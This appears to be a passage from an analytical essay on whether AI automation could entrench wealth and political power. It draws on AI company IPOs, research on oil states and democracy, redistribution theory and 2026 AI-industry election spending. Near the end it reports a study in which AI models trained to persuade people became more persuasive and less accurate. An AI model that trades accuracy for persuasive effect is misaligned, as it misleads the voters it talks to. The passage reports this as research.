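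Events in 2026 have weakened this part of the argument. Its example of a company closed to ordinary savers was xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, and SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. In November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to an Associated Press report by Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. OpenAI doesn't plan to go public before 2027. Trammell had already softened the claim in June, when he told Patel that private firms made up well under 20% of the value of American companies of any size. He guessed that investing across the whole economy would get easier in the long run.

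However, by the time the public could buy shares, Anthropic was already worth $1.5 trillion, and the offering covered only about 5% of the company. Somebody who had invested at a hypothetical valuation of $15 billion would have made up to a hundred times their money by then. For a buyer in November to do as well, Anthropic would have to be worth $150 trillion, which is more than the world earns in a year. Some ordinary savers did have an indirect stake earlier, because public companies can own parts of private ones, as Microsoft does with OpenAI.

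Buyers' returns also differed on the first day of trading. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. Investors who got shares at the offer price were up 17% at the close, while anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 13%. One day is weak evidence about long-run returns, but it shows that people who are allowed to buy a share may not be able to get it at the same price as other investors.

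Most people's bigger problem is that they have little to invest. Trammell and Patel give the distribution of publicly traded shares among American households in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Part of all shares they own |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

If American households had bought the whole Anthropic offering in these proportions, the poorest half would have held about $12 worth per household. Opening private markets to everyone would help people in the middle who have savings to invest, but it would do almost nothing for the 42% of Americans who owned no shares at all in 2022.

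It is also uncertain whether the gains from AI will go to AI companies. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth from railways went to their users rather than to railway engineers or owners. Imas compared AI with electricity, which enriched the businesses that used it, and with social media, where the platforms kept the profits. If AI resembles electricity, an investor in a low-fee fund that holds every large company would share in the gains without having to guess which laboratory wins.

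### Countries that own little AI capital

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. A poor country can grow by importing existing machines for its underused workers to operate, while rich countries have to invent better technology. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end this catch-up growth. A robot factory would be no more productive in a country with many workers than in one with few, so incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with.

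Suppose one country is 20 times as rich per person as another. If the poor country grows by 6% a year and the rich one by 2%, the poor country catches up in 78 years. If both live off capital that grows at the same rate, the poor country gets richer, but the rich one always stays 20 times as rich. A slightly higher saving rate in the rich country would widen the gap.

Natural resources could help some countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil rather than its workers. But the owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

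Patel asked Imas and Trammell what they would tell the governments of India or Nigeria. Trammell would prioritize buying shares in the companies that stand to gain, perhaps through a national investment fund, while also training people to use AI in case progress is slow. He thinks small savings could grow large, because returns would probably be very high in a world with cheap robots. At 30% a year, $1,000 becomes nearly $14,000 in a decade. Imas was hopeful about free AI models, which might give Nigeria the same abilities as the leading companies within six to nine months. He also described a much worse possibility, in which poor countries lose their export customers, as they do in Laine's scenario.

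Buying shares early is sensible advice, but the countries that need it most find it hardest to follow, because a government that struggles to pay for clinics has little money to invest in foreign companies.

### Who would bear a tax on capital?

Albrecht also objects to the remedy, a tax on capital. Suppose savers insist on a return of 4% after tax. If the government takes 20% of capital income, an investment has to earn 5% before tax. Projects that would have earned 4.5% don't happen, so workers have fewer machines and wages fall. He argues that the tax conflicts with Trammell and Patel's own scenario, which needs capital that grows quickly and moves easily, because a tax shrinks that sort of capital the most. Worldwide agreement would stop owners from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing it.

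Trammell and Patel accept much of this. They wrote in their original essay that a capital tax would slow growth more in an automated economy than it does today, but would still be worth having to limit inequality. In a note added a few days before Albrecht's reply, they observe that a flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared out equally, wouldn't discourage saving. It would still allow ownership to become completely concentrated, which is what worries them.

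The two sides are partly answering different questions. Albrecht asks what a tax would do to wages while most people still earn them, and his calculation leaves out whatever the government would pay people from the proceeds. Trammell and Patel ask who will own things after wages have become a minor part of income. According to ICLE's *Brian Albrecht Cited in The New York Times on AI Tax Proposals*, Albrecht has since maintained that taxing capital is counterproductive as long as AI hasn't fully displaced human labour. The transition is difficult because a tax could still reduce wages, but waiting would let fortunes grow.

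### For good?

Large fortunes have usually broken up. Founders die, heirs spend the money or invest it badly, and new entrepreneurs overtake old families. Patel suggested that before index funds, even cautious heirs found it hard to make a fortune grow as fast as the economy, because most of the growth came from a few companies that they could easily miss.

Trammell and Patel think AI could remove these limits. If AI does the work of entrepreneurs, new companies would belong to whoever already owns the AI. Anyone with enough money could buy good investment advice. Trusts can already stop heirs from spending an inheritance quickly, and owners might live much longer. A family that did waste its fortune could never earn it back. American foundations have to spend 5% of their assets a year, but that would barely slow their growth if they earned 30%.

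This shows how inequality could last, but permanent inequality requires much more. Zvi's blog post *Dos Capital* lists the mostly unstated assumptions that the argument needs. Humans, rather than AI systems, have to remain the main owners of capital, and they have to keep making sound decisions when machines think far better than they do. Governments have to leave the fortunes alone, and everyone has to keep respecting property rights on any scale, even over whole galaxies. Zvi accepts that extreme inequality follows if all of these assumptions hold, but doesn't think such a world would last.

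Some of these assumptions also conflict, because a government strong enough to protect a trillionaire's property for centuries could also tax it. Trammell and Patel themselves expect automation to make redistribution politically easier as long as democracy lasts, because nobody will need high pay as a reward for hard work and people tend to resent inherited wealth more than earned wealth.

A single act of redistribution wouldn't be enough, though. If a government took half of the thrifty family's fortune in the fiftieth year and changed nothing else, the 17-fold gap would return in about twelve years. To keep the families' wealth close, the government would have to keep intervening for as long as they saved differently, so people without capital would need a government that took their side for generations.

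## Do governments neglect people they do not depend on?

In most of the slow scenarios, governments stop needing people's work and then stop looking after them. Oil states are the closest thing to a test, because some of their governments have relied for decades on revenue that few citizens helped to produce. Oil seems to make it harder for people in countries that are already authoritarian to regain a say in government, but the evidence on whether people also lose schools, clinics and a decent income is much more mixed.

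### Oil and democracy

Specialists on the Middle East had long suspected that oil kept the region's governments authoritarian. But nearly all of them were authoritarian, so comparing them couldn't separate the effect of oil from that of religion or colonial history. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, with its score on a 0–10 scale of democracy five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and how democratic the country had been before.

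Countries that relied on oil scored lower. The estimated loss was 1.5 points for a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995. Food and other farm exports had no such effect, which fits the theory, since farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them instead of the government. The loss was much smaller in richer countries. In Ross's example, a country of 20 million people starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year. It would lose about 0.9 points if its average income had been $800, but less than 0.2 if it had been $8,000.

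A footnote in the article weakens this result considerably. When Ross compared each country only with its own past, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. Oil states may therefore have been less democratic for some other lasting reason. But oil wealth doesn't change much within most countries over 27 years, so this test could easily miss a real effect.

Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) is built around the same objection. It follows countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they found only eight in which more resource income went with less democracy. In 19 it went with more democracy, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

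In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross replied that most of those two centuries are uninformative. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over their oil industries or forced the companies to accept worse terms. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. When Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's models and allowed for a change around 1980, they found that oil held back democracy only after the change.

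They also pointed out that comparing oil states with their own past isn't enough, because the rest of the world was changing too. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries changed far more. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500.

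This timing is useful for the comparison with AI, because oil seems to have harmed democracy only once governments received the money. Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that receiving the money was the reason. They also estimate that the effect is modest, with oil explaining about 3% of the variation in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984. They think the models they borrowed understate the effect, since other studies find that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies.

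That narrower claim has held up best. Ross (2015), who is not neutral in this dispute, reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that a political resource curse exists, but they too find substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. There are exceptions, however. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

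Most researchers have also not measured quite what the theory describes. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* says that the main theories are about the share of government revenue that doesn't come from taxes, and that poor data have hampered attempts to test them. A country can have a lot of oil and still tax its people heavily. The AI scenarios make the same claim about where the money comes from, so the evidence for them has the same weakness.

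### Less say, but better health

People can lose political influence without becoming poorer. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) studied countries that were not resource-rich until they made major discoveries after 1950. Their income per person rose and stayed higher, education levels rose, and infant mortality fell, but their democratic institutions weakened. This closely resembles the more comfortable scenarios of AI entrenchment, in which most people live well but have no say in how they are governed.

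*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) reports that most other studies of welfare in resource-rich countries find worse results on measures such as school enrolment, health spending and child deaths. It also identifies a flaw in many of these studies, which compare oil states with other countries of the same income. If a country with an income of $3,000 a person strikes oil and reaches $15,000, its schools may improve but still be worse than those of a country that reached $15,000 through decades of industry. Comparing the two would suggest that oil harmed education, even though children in the oil state are better taught than they would have been without it.

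The comparison still suggests that the oil government does less for its people than it could afford to. Whether this counts as neglect depends on the standard, because an oil state can leave its citizens better off than before and still keep most of the new wealth from them. A government living off AI might do the same on a much larger scale, and its citizens could have good hospitals while their share of the country's income shrank towards nothing.

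### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Eibl and Hertog begin with Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource incomes slightly above $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014. A single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s onwards, and both countries were desperately poor when those men took over. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, and most people still live in abject poverty while the president's small circle controls the oil money.

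The contrast is striking but imperfect. One figure measures infant deaths and the other child deaths, which include infant deaths, so using the same measure for both countries could not make Equatorial Guinea look any better. A bigger problem is that Equatorial Guinea began producing oil in quantity only in the 1990s, about a quarter of a century after Oman, so for much of the period it was a poor dictatorship without oil wealth. But its record was bad even after the oil arrived. In 2010 its death rate was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

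Oman's own history is better evidence, because the country had oil for several years before its government did much for its people. Sultan Said, who ruled when production began in the 1960s, was obsessed with avoiding debt and thought education was dangerous. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". In his 1968 budget, he allocated 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education.

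By then a rebellion had begun in the southern region of Dhofar. In 1968 it became openly Marxist and aimed to overthrow the government of the whole country. One of its main grievances was that Oman stayed poor while its oil income grew. A second group started organising in the cities the following year. In July 1970 the sultan's son, Qaboos, deposed his father with British backing. Qaboos and the British both believed that only rapid development would prevent a revolution, and he announced schools, clinics and water supplies within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973.

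Oil let Qaboos pay for both welfare and military force. The army still received 45% of a much larger budget in 1975, and it had defeated the Dhofar rebels by 1976.

### What the threat of revolt achieved

One country's history isn't enough to show that revolts generally produce welfare, especially when British advisers had so much influence there. Eibl and Hertog therefore looked for the same pattern worldwide. They identified countries where a mass movement seriously threatened the regime, and separated movements that wanted to take over the central government from those that wanted a region to break away. They then compared each country with a weighted average of countries that had no such movement and had followed a similar path until the threat emerged. The estimated effect is the difference between the two over the next 15 years.

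| Type of threat | Secondary enrolment | Primary enrolment | Equal access to health care (0–4 scale) | Equal access to education (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of the centre, oil-rich | +15.0 points | +9.7 points | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Takeover of the centre, oil-poor | −0.5 points | −5.9 points | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Breakaway region, oil-rich | +0.4 points | −8.9 points | +0.06 | +0.36 |
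| Breakaway region, oil-poor | −5.5 points | +11.5 points | +0.05 | −0.12 |

Only oil-rich governments that faced a threat to their control of the central government improved on every measure, because only they had both a motive and the money. A government without oil may be just as threatened, but it has to choose between spending on soldiers and spending on schools. A government facing separatists gains little from better clinics, because the separatists want their own state.

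The 15-point gain in secondary enrolment comes from only nine countries, and some of the results for separatists come from three or four, so the odd figures in the lower rows don't mean much. The core result also holds only for left-wing movements, which were the most likely to demand redistribution. The AI scenarios depend most on the claim that oil-rich rulers who face no threat treat their people worse than rulers without oil do. Eibl and Hertog expect this from theory but didn't test it.

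Even so, the study supports a more specific version of the argument than the one in most of these stories. Oman's rulers had oil and didn't need their people's work either before or after 1970, but the danger of ignoring the public had changed.

### If nobody can revolt

Drago and Laine conclude from this research that if rulers are generous because they fear revolt, AI surveillance and armed drones would remove their reason to be generous.

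Suppose a ruler of five million people values his position at $100 billion and has a 10% chance of losing it to a revolt. A welfare programme that halves that chance is worth $5 billion to him, or $1,000 per subject. If surveillance and drones have already cut the chance to 0.1%, the same programme is worth only $50 million, or $10 per subject. He would still have rivals in the palace, as Sultan Said did, but he could buy them off individually without building schools.

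However, AI might make welfare so cheap that rulers would provide it even if they had only a weak motive. If machines could run a good clinic for almost nothing, a ruler might provide one out of vanity, religious duty or mild pity. The example also assumes that rulers would trust their machines completely. A dictator who worried that the drones might malfunction, or that a general might control them, could keep spending money to stay popular in case he needed public support.

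Drago and Laine also worry that rulers could later withdraw this welfare, but that hasn't happened in Oman. Its left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government kept providing generous services for decades. Eibl and Hertog explain that welfare tends to last because cutting it gives opponents something to rally around. But this protection works only while opponents are able to rally, so the technology that removes the threat of revolt would also weaken one of the main reasons welfare outlasts that threat.

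*Refinancing the Rentier State* (Gengler, Shockley and Ewers, 2019) describes Gulf governments trying to shrink their deficits by introducing taxes and reducing subsidies that had supported citizens for generations. Observers expected this to be politically difficult because citizens were used to receiving benefits in return for their loyalty. A state with plenty of AI income might never face such a deficit, but if it did, its citizens would be less able to object.

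### Why Norway may be hard to copy

Norway is the best evidence that a government can grow rich from a resource and still look after its people. It has saved its oil income in a national fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for every Norwegian, and it remains a stable democracy with some of the highest living standards in the world.

Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that many countries could repeat it. Norway had been a democracy since it became independent in 1905, more than sixty years before it found oil. It also had an honest and capable civil service, reliable courts and a press that watched what politicians did with the money. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who finds it hard to say how far countries with a different history could copy Norway.

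Drago and Laine cite *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) to support the idea that earlier democracy protects a country. This study also uses artificial twins, for 12 developing countries. Most of them ended up less democratic than their twins, but the two that had been strong democracies before the oil discoveries, India and Colombia, showed no significant change.

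This support is weaker than it first appears. Norway isn't in the sample. The main analysis examines the peak in a country's oil discoveries, not the arrival of oil money, so Colombia's date is 1992. Neither India nor Colombia depended on oil. In the years before the peak, income from natural resources was roughly 2% of India's economy and 7% of Colombia's. Malaysia, which also scored fairly high for democracy, dropped out because the method couldn't construct a good twin for it.

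Some of the remaining twins are hard to believe. Vietnam's is about a third Bulgaria and nearly a third Mali, with smaller parts of Jordan, Portugal, Singapore and Malawi. The twin becomes a democracy, unlike the real Vietnam. But Vietnam's date is 1975, the year the Communists won the war, and their victory is a far more obvious reason for the difference than the pattern of oil discoveries.

Guyana may eventually provide a better test. ExxonMobil found vast oil deposits there in 2015, when the country was an established but fragile democracy. Oil now provides over 37% of government revenue, and the national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. The governing party lost the 2020 election and refused to give up power for five months. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) concludes from 11 interviews and data on the country's politics that oil didn't cause this. It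 attributes the crisis to winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country and parties with little commitment to democracy, both of which existed long before the oil. This is persuasive for 2020, when oil production had barely begun, but it is too soon to know how a decade of oil money will affect the country.

A country that starts out democratic may not stay that way. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades as an oil exporter before its democracy collapsed under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro.

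A more basic problem with using Norway as a model for an AI economy is that the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians. Most of its revenue comes from outside the oil sector, from an economy in which people work, earn wages and pay tax. They can also strike, and they staff the army and the ministries. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a large extra income without neglecting its people, but no country has yet been able to replace nearly all of its workers, so there is no example of what a democracy would do in that position.

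Norway was also able to tax oil profits at 78%, because an oil field can't move to another country. An AI company could move some of its chips and all of its software, so a small country would find it harder to tax it that heavily. The United States could probably set a higher tax than most countries, because so many of the leading AI companies are there.

### Did people gain rights because they were useful?

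Drago and Laine place the oil states within a much longer history in which ordinary people gained rights when rulers came to depend on them. Ian Morris gives the broadest version of this history. He argues that farming favoured hierarchy and industry favoured more freedom because of how each kind of society gets its energy. If he is right, an economy run by AI could favour different values again.

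This is hard to test because liberal ideas spread alongside industry, and some industrial countries remained dictatorships for a long time. The Soviet Union badly needed educated workers and trained millions of them, but didn't let them choose their government.

*Anarchy as Architect* makes the narrower claim that power became more widely shared when plentiful iron replaced scarce bronze in weapons. Athens fits this well, since its poor citizens rowed the warships that protected the city and voted in its assembly. But the kings of Assyria equipped huge armies with iron and ran one of the most autocratic empires of the ancient world. Cheap weapons may have made it possible, but not likely, for ordinary people to gain power.

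The world wars are the clearest modern example. About four in ten British men couldn't vote before the First World War. Parliament gave the vote to nearly all of them in 1918, when it would have been awkward to refuse men still fighting in the trenches. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage have argued that governments taxed the rich heavily mainly when they conscripted large armies, and that extending the vote alone had much less effect.

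Their explanation is partly about fairness, though. Conscription made people think that the rich, who often profited from the war, should make a sacrifice too. The war made this moral argument persuasive, which is different from soldiers using their bargaining power. Usefulness also doesn't fully explain which women got the vote, or when. When Britain gave women the vote in 1918, it included only those over 30, which left out most of the young women who had worked in the weapons factories. New Zealand had given all women the vote in 1893 without a great war.

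The Gulf states fit the theory even less well. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, about nine in ten residents are foreigners. They do most of the work, but they have few rights and can lose their permission to stay. Citizens do much less of the work and are treated far better. Slavery is a more extreme case, since enslaved people were very useful to their owners and had almost no rights. Being useful helps people only if they can leave, make trouble or refuse to work, and if their employer can't easily replace them.

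Britain's abolition of slavery is the usual example of a government acting on conscience against its own interest. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 while it was still profitable, and in 1833 it voted to end slavery in most of the empire. The government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its annual spending, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Hundreds of thousands of Britons who had no economic reason to care had signed petitions for abolition. Fear also played a part, because a huge revolt in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 had made slavery look increasingly dangerous to maintain.

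Abolition shows that people can win freedom partly through the efforts of sympathetic outsiders. But those outsiders had some influence of their own, since they could petition Parliament, boycott sugar and, in some cases, vote. In a country where AI had left nearly everyone without such influence, the only people able to help might be members of the elite or foreigners.

Care for people who can't work is a more direct test, because the state gets little back from it. In 1975 the United States guaranteed free public education to every child with a disability, however severe. Many of these children would never pay much tax. Parents and disabled people had campaigned for the law, and courts had begun to rule in their favour. Later reforms were partly self-interested. In the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, Congress wrote that discrimination costs the country billions of dollars by keeping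 people dependent and unproductive. But the 1975 law also covered children too severely disabled for that argument to apply.

Other governments have treated the same kind of people very differently. Nazi Germany murdered about 70,000 disabled people in gas chambers in 1940 and 1941, and its propaganda presented them as a burden on everyone who worked. Hitler halted the gassings after public protests, including a sermon by a Catholic bishop, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. Disabled people had little economic leverage in either country, so the difference in their treatment came from what the people in power believed and who was able to stop them.

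These cases are good evidence that governments do not always abandon people who produce nothing, but weaker evidence about a future in which nobody's work is needed. Like pensioners, disabled people have always lived among a majority that did work. Many of those workers had disabled relatives, so politicians who cut this support had to answer to people they depended on.

### Where AI would differ from oil

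Oil states have always depended partly on their own people and on the outside world. Gulf states rely on foreigners for many essential jobs, and a strike by oil workers can still frighten a government, as it did in Iran in 1978. If AI and robots could do all of this work, rulers would be more independent than those of oil states have ever been.

Oil states depend on other countries to buy their oil and to sell them food, machines and weapons. Foreign customers can refuse to buy, and suppliers can impose conditions. A large country with advanced AI and its own factories, farms and mines could make most of what it wanted at home, so foreigners would have less influence over its government. A small country that rented its AI from an American or Chinese company would depend on that company, and its government might have to worry more about the company than about its own citizens.

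Foreign protectors have both encouraged and discouraged welfare in oil states. Britain pressed Oman's rulers to build schools and clinics, but outside support can also let a ruler ignore the public because he needs allies at home less. Eibl and Hertog found tentative evidence that revolts led regimes to provide welfare even when they didn't rely on foreign support. The leading AI powers would have no protector to influence how they treat their public. Weaker states might still face outside pressure, as in Laine's scenario, where the United States and China remove some of the cruellest rulers.

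These differences all make the AI version look worse, but the starting point makes it look better. Most of the evidence that oil harms politics comes from poor or authoritarian countries, where oil helped rulers stay in power. Many leading AI companies are in the United States, a rich country with a long history of elections, and oil has had no clear average effect on democracies. American voters would also start with their rights and have some years to use them before machines could do most jobs. Oil offers little guidance about what would happen after that, because even in the richest oil democracy the government has always needed most of its voters.

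## Could elections and laws survive and yet stop mattering?

If AI took most jobs in a country with free elections, a small minority would have nearly all the income and most voters would have little or none. Those voters could still elect a party that promised to tax the minority and share out the money, and they wouldn't have to strike or fight to get it.

Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard modeled this reasoning in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981). In their model, the government taxes all income at a single rate and pays everybody the same amount, and the voter in the middle of the income range chooses the rate. Suppose average income is $100,000, and each percentage point of tax reduces it by $1,000 because people work and invest less. At a tax rate t, everyone then receives $100,000 × t × (1 − t). A middle voter with a secure wage of $60,000 does best with a tax of 20%,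 which leaves $48,000 of the wage and pays out $16,000. A middle voter with no wage does best with a tax of 50%, which pays out $25,000.

The figures are invented, but they show why losing wages should make a majority much keener on redistribution, and also more united, since few of its members would pay the tax. Anyone who expects elections to continue but stop mattering has to explain what would prevent this.

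### Do majorities tax the rich?

Real democracies redistribute less than the model predicts. In *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues compared countries between 1960 and 2010 and found that becoming a democracy raised tax revenue as a share of the economy but had no consistent effect on inequality. Governments can spend the extra revenue on things that mainly help the middle class, and rich people can protect themselves through informal influence.

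In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the history that Drago and Laine rely on, Walter Scheidel makes the more sweeping claim that only total war, revolution, state collapse and plague have greatly reduced inequality. The Black Death killed so many workers that the survivors could demand much higher wages. In Japan, the richest 1% received 19.9% of income in 1938 and 6.4% in 1945, after years of total war. Scheidel also examined land reform, economic crises, education and the spread of the vote, and found that none reliably reduced inequality greatly without violence.

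Scheidel's critics dispute both halves of the argument. Guido Alfani has found that the severe plague of 1630 didn't reduce inequality in northern Italy, partly because rich families had by then learned to keep their estates undivided. Inequality fell in most of Latin America in the 2000s without a war or revolution, though Scheidel doubted that this would last. Daniel Waldenström argues in *Richer and More Equal* (2024) that wealth in Western countries became more equal in the 20th century mainly because ordinary people bought homes and built up pensions, and much less because war and taxes destroyed fortunes.

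The dispute matters less for AI than it first seems, because both sides mostly describe processes that depend on labour. Plague helped workers by making them scarce, and total war helped them because armies and factories needed them. The households Waldenström describes bought their homes and pensions out of wages. If machines did the work, a plague wouldn't raise anybody's pay, and people without wages couldn't become property owners by saving. That would leave revolution, collapse and the vote as ways to reduce inequality. History gives little reason to expect much from the vote, although voters would have more to gain from using it than any electorate before them.

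### Whose preferences become policy?

*Testing Theories of American Politics*, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), is the best-known evidence that American elections already decide less than people think. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated the views of people in the middle of the income range and of people richer than 90% of Americans, and recorded which side the main interest groups took.

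Gilens and Page found that a policy change happened about 45% of the time when four in five affluent people supported it, and about 18% of the time when only one in five did. Once they accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the views of average citizens made almost no difference.

Later researchers questioned how much this proves. Omar Bashir (2015) ran the same method on simulated data and found that it tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, pointed out that the middle and the affluent agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Peter Enns (2015) added that the two groups want such similar things that the middle would usually get what it wanted even if politicians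 listened only to the affluent, a situation Gilens called "democracy by coincidence".

If Gilens is right, AI could be much worse for the public than these reassuring figures suggest. A surgeon and a shop assistant both want jobs, safe streets and decent schools, but a person who owns robots and a person who lives on a state payment might agree on much less, and would disagree most about the size of the payment. The affluent people in the study were also a tenth of the population, or more than 30 million people today, and most of them worked for a living. AI could take their jobs too, which would put many of them on the same side as the shop assistant. The study provides very little evidence about what a few thousand owners could get if nearly everyone else opposed them.

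### Who gets on the ballot?

An elite that controlled nominations could allow honest elections. In Brain's *Manna* and Hadshar's election sketch, voters can choose only among candidates who suit the rich.

This has happened to elections in Texas and Hong Kong. From 1923, Texas barred Black citizens from voting in the Democratic primary. They could still vote in the November general election if they had paid the poll tax, but that vote hardly mattered because the Democrat almost always won. The Supreme Court ended the practice in 1944. In 2021, Hong Kong's authorities introduced a committee to screen every candidate and cut the number of directly elected seats in the legislature to 20 out of 90. Turnout fell to 30%, from 58% in 2016.

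In both cases the people in charge openly used the law to shut others out. In the slow scenarios, money or AI advice would have to achieve the same result while anyone could still stand for office. American primaries look like the easiest place for this to happen, since few people vote in them and voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates. But money didn't decide the biggest test so far, a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that an industry network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and a rival network spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination still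 went to a critic of the industry.

### What AI money bought in the 2026 midterms

Most of this money went through super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Sataua puts AI super PAC spending for the whole election cycle at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, uses a different tracker and gets $72.3 million. Of that, $27.9 million came from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules.

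| Groups | Main backers | Aim | Record in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | Light regulation, with one national law that overrides the states | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic's chief executive and researchers; Anthropic funds a linked nonprofit | Binding safety rules for the leading AI companies | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
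| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making AI-industry money a liability for politicians | Every candidate they opposed lost |

In South Carolina, the industry side spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. By October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

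Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that the industry's groups did badly while the safety groups "won big". Party labels explain the results at least as well. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Public First did well with the Democrats it backed and badly with the Republicans. In one Florida district, the two networks backed opposite sides and the industry's candidate won. The simplest explanation is that he was the Democrat. Hashim agrees that AI didn't decide most people's votes. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85* that more of them cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

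The ballot measures are better evidence because they were directly about data centres. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. If that happens, ordinary voters will have delayed a large part of the AI build-out without going on strike or persuading any billionaires. But these votes were refusals, and nobody has yet asked American voters in a comparable way whether they want to own part of the machines.

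Some of the winning side's money in November came from people who had grown rich from AI, so the result was not a defeat for AI wealth in general. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit linked to Public First, although *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company ruled out spending it on elections. The owners of AI disagreed about regulation, which gave the public a wealthy ally, but they might agree much more readily about a heavy tax on AI capital.

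### Influence between elections

Wealth may give people more influence over officials after an election than over voters before it. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on whom Americans choose in general elections. In an experiment they published in 2016, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet its members. Senior policymakers were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when the organisation said the attendees were donors.

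Fear of a campaign group can also affect a vote in Congress before the group has spent anything. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry, whose methods the AI groups copied, gets much of its leverage from politicians' belief that it can end their careers. Its main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, which made its record look formidable, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. The industry took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024, then spent $64 million to keep him out in 2026, but he won. Politicians now have less reason to be afraid, and Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI law early in 2027, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

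The AI industry had been getting much of what it wanted by other means. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, but that December the president signed an executive order against such laws instead. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* describes the order as challenging the will of voters in states run by both parties. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that campaigns against the big technology companies, says the industry also won research tax breaks it had sought for years. But this quiet influence became a public issue once enough people disliked the results. Tech Oversight counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024.

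### What voters know

Voters can't punish a decision they don't know about, and they might not object to one that a trusted AI adviser has defended. Hadshar's Apex story depends on this. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to AI models about political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the changes that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

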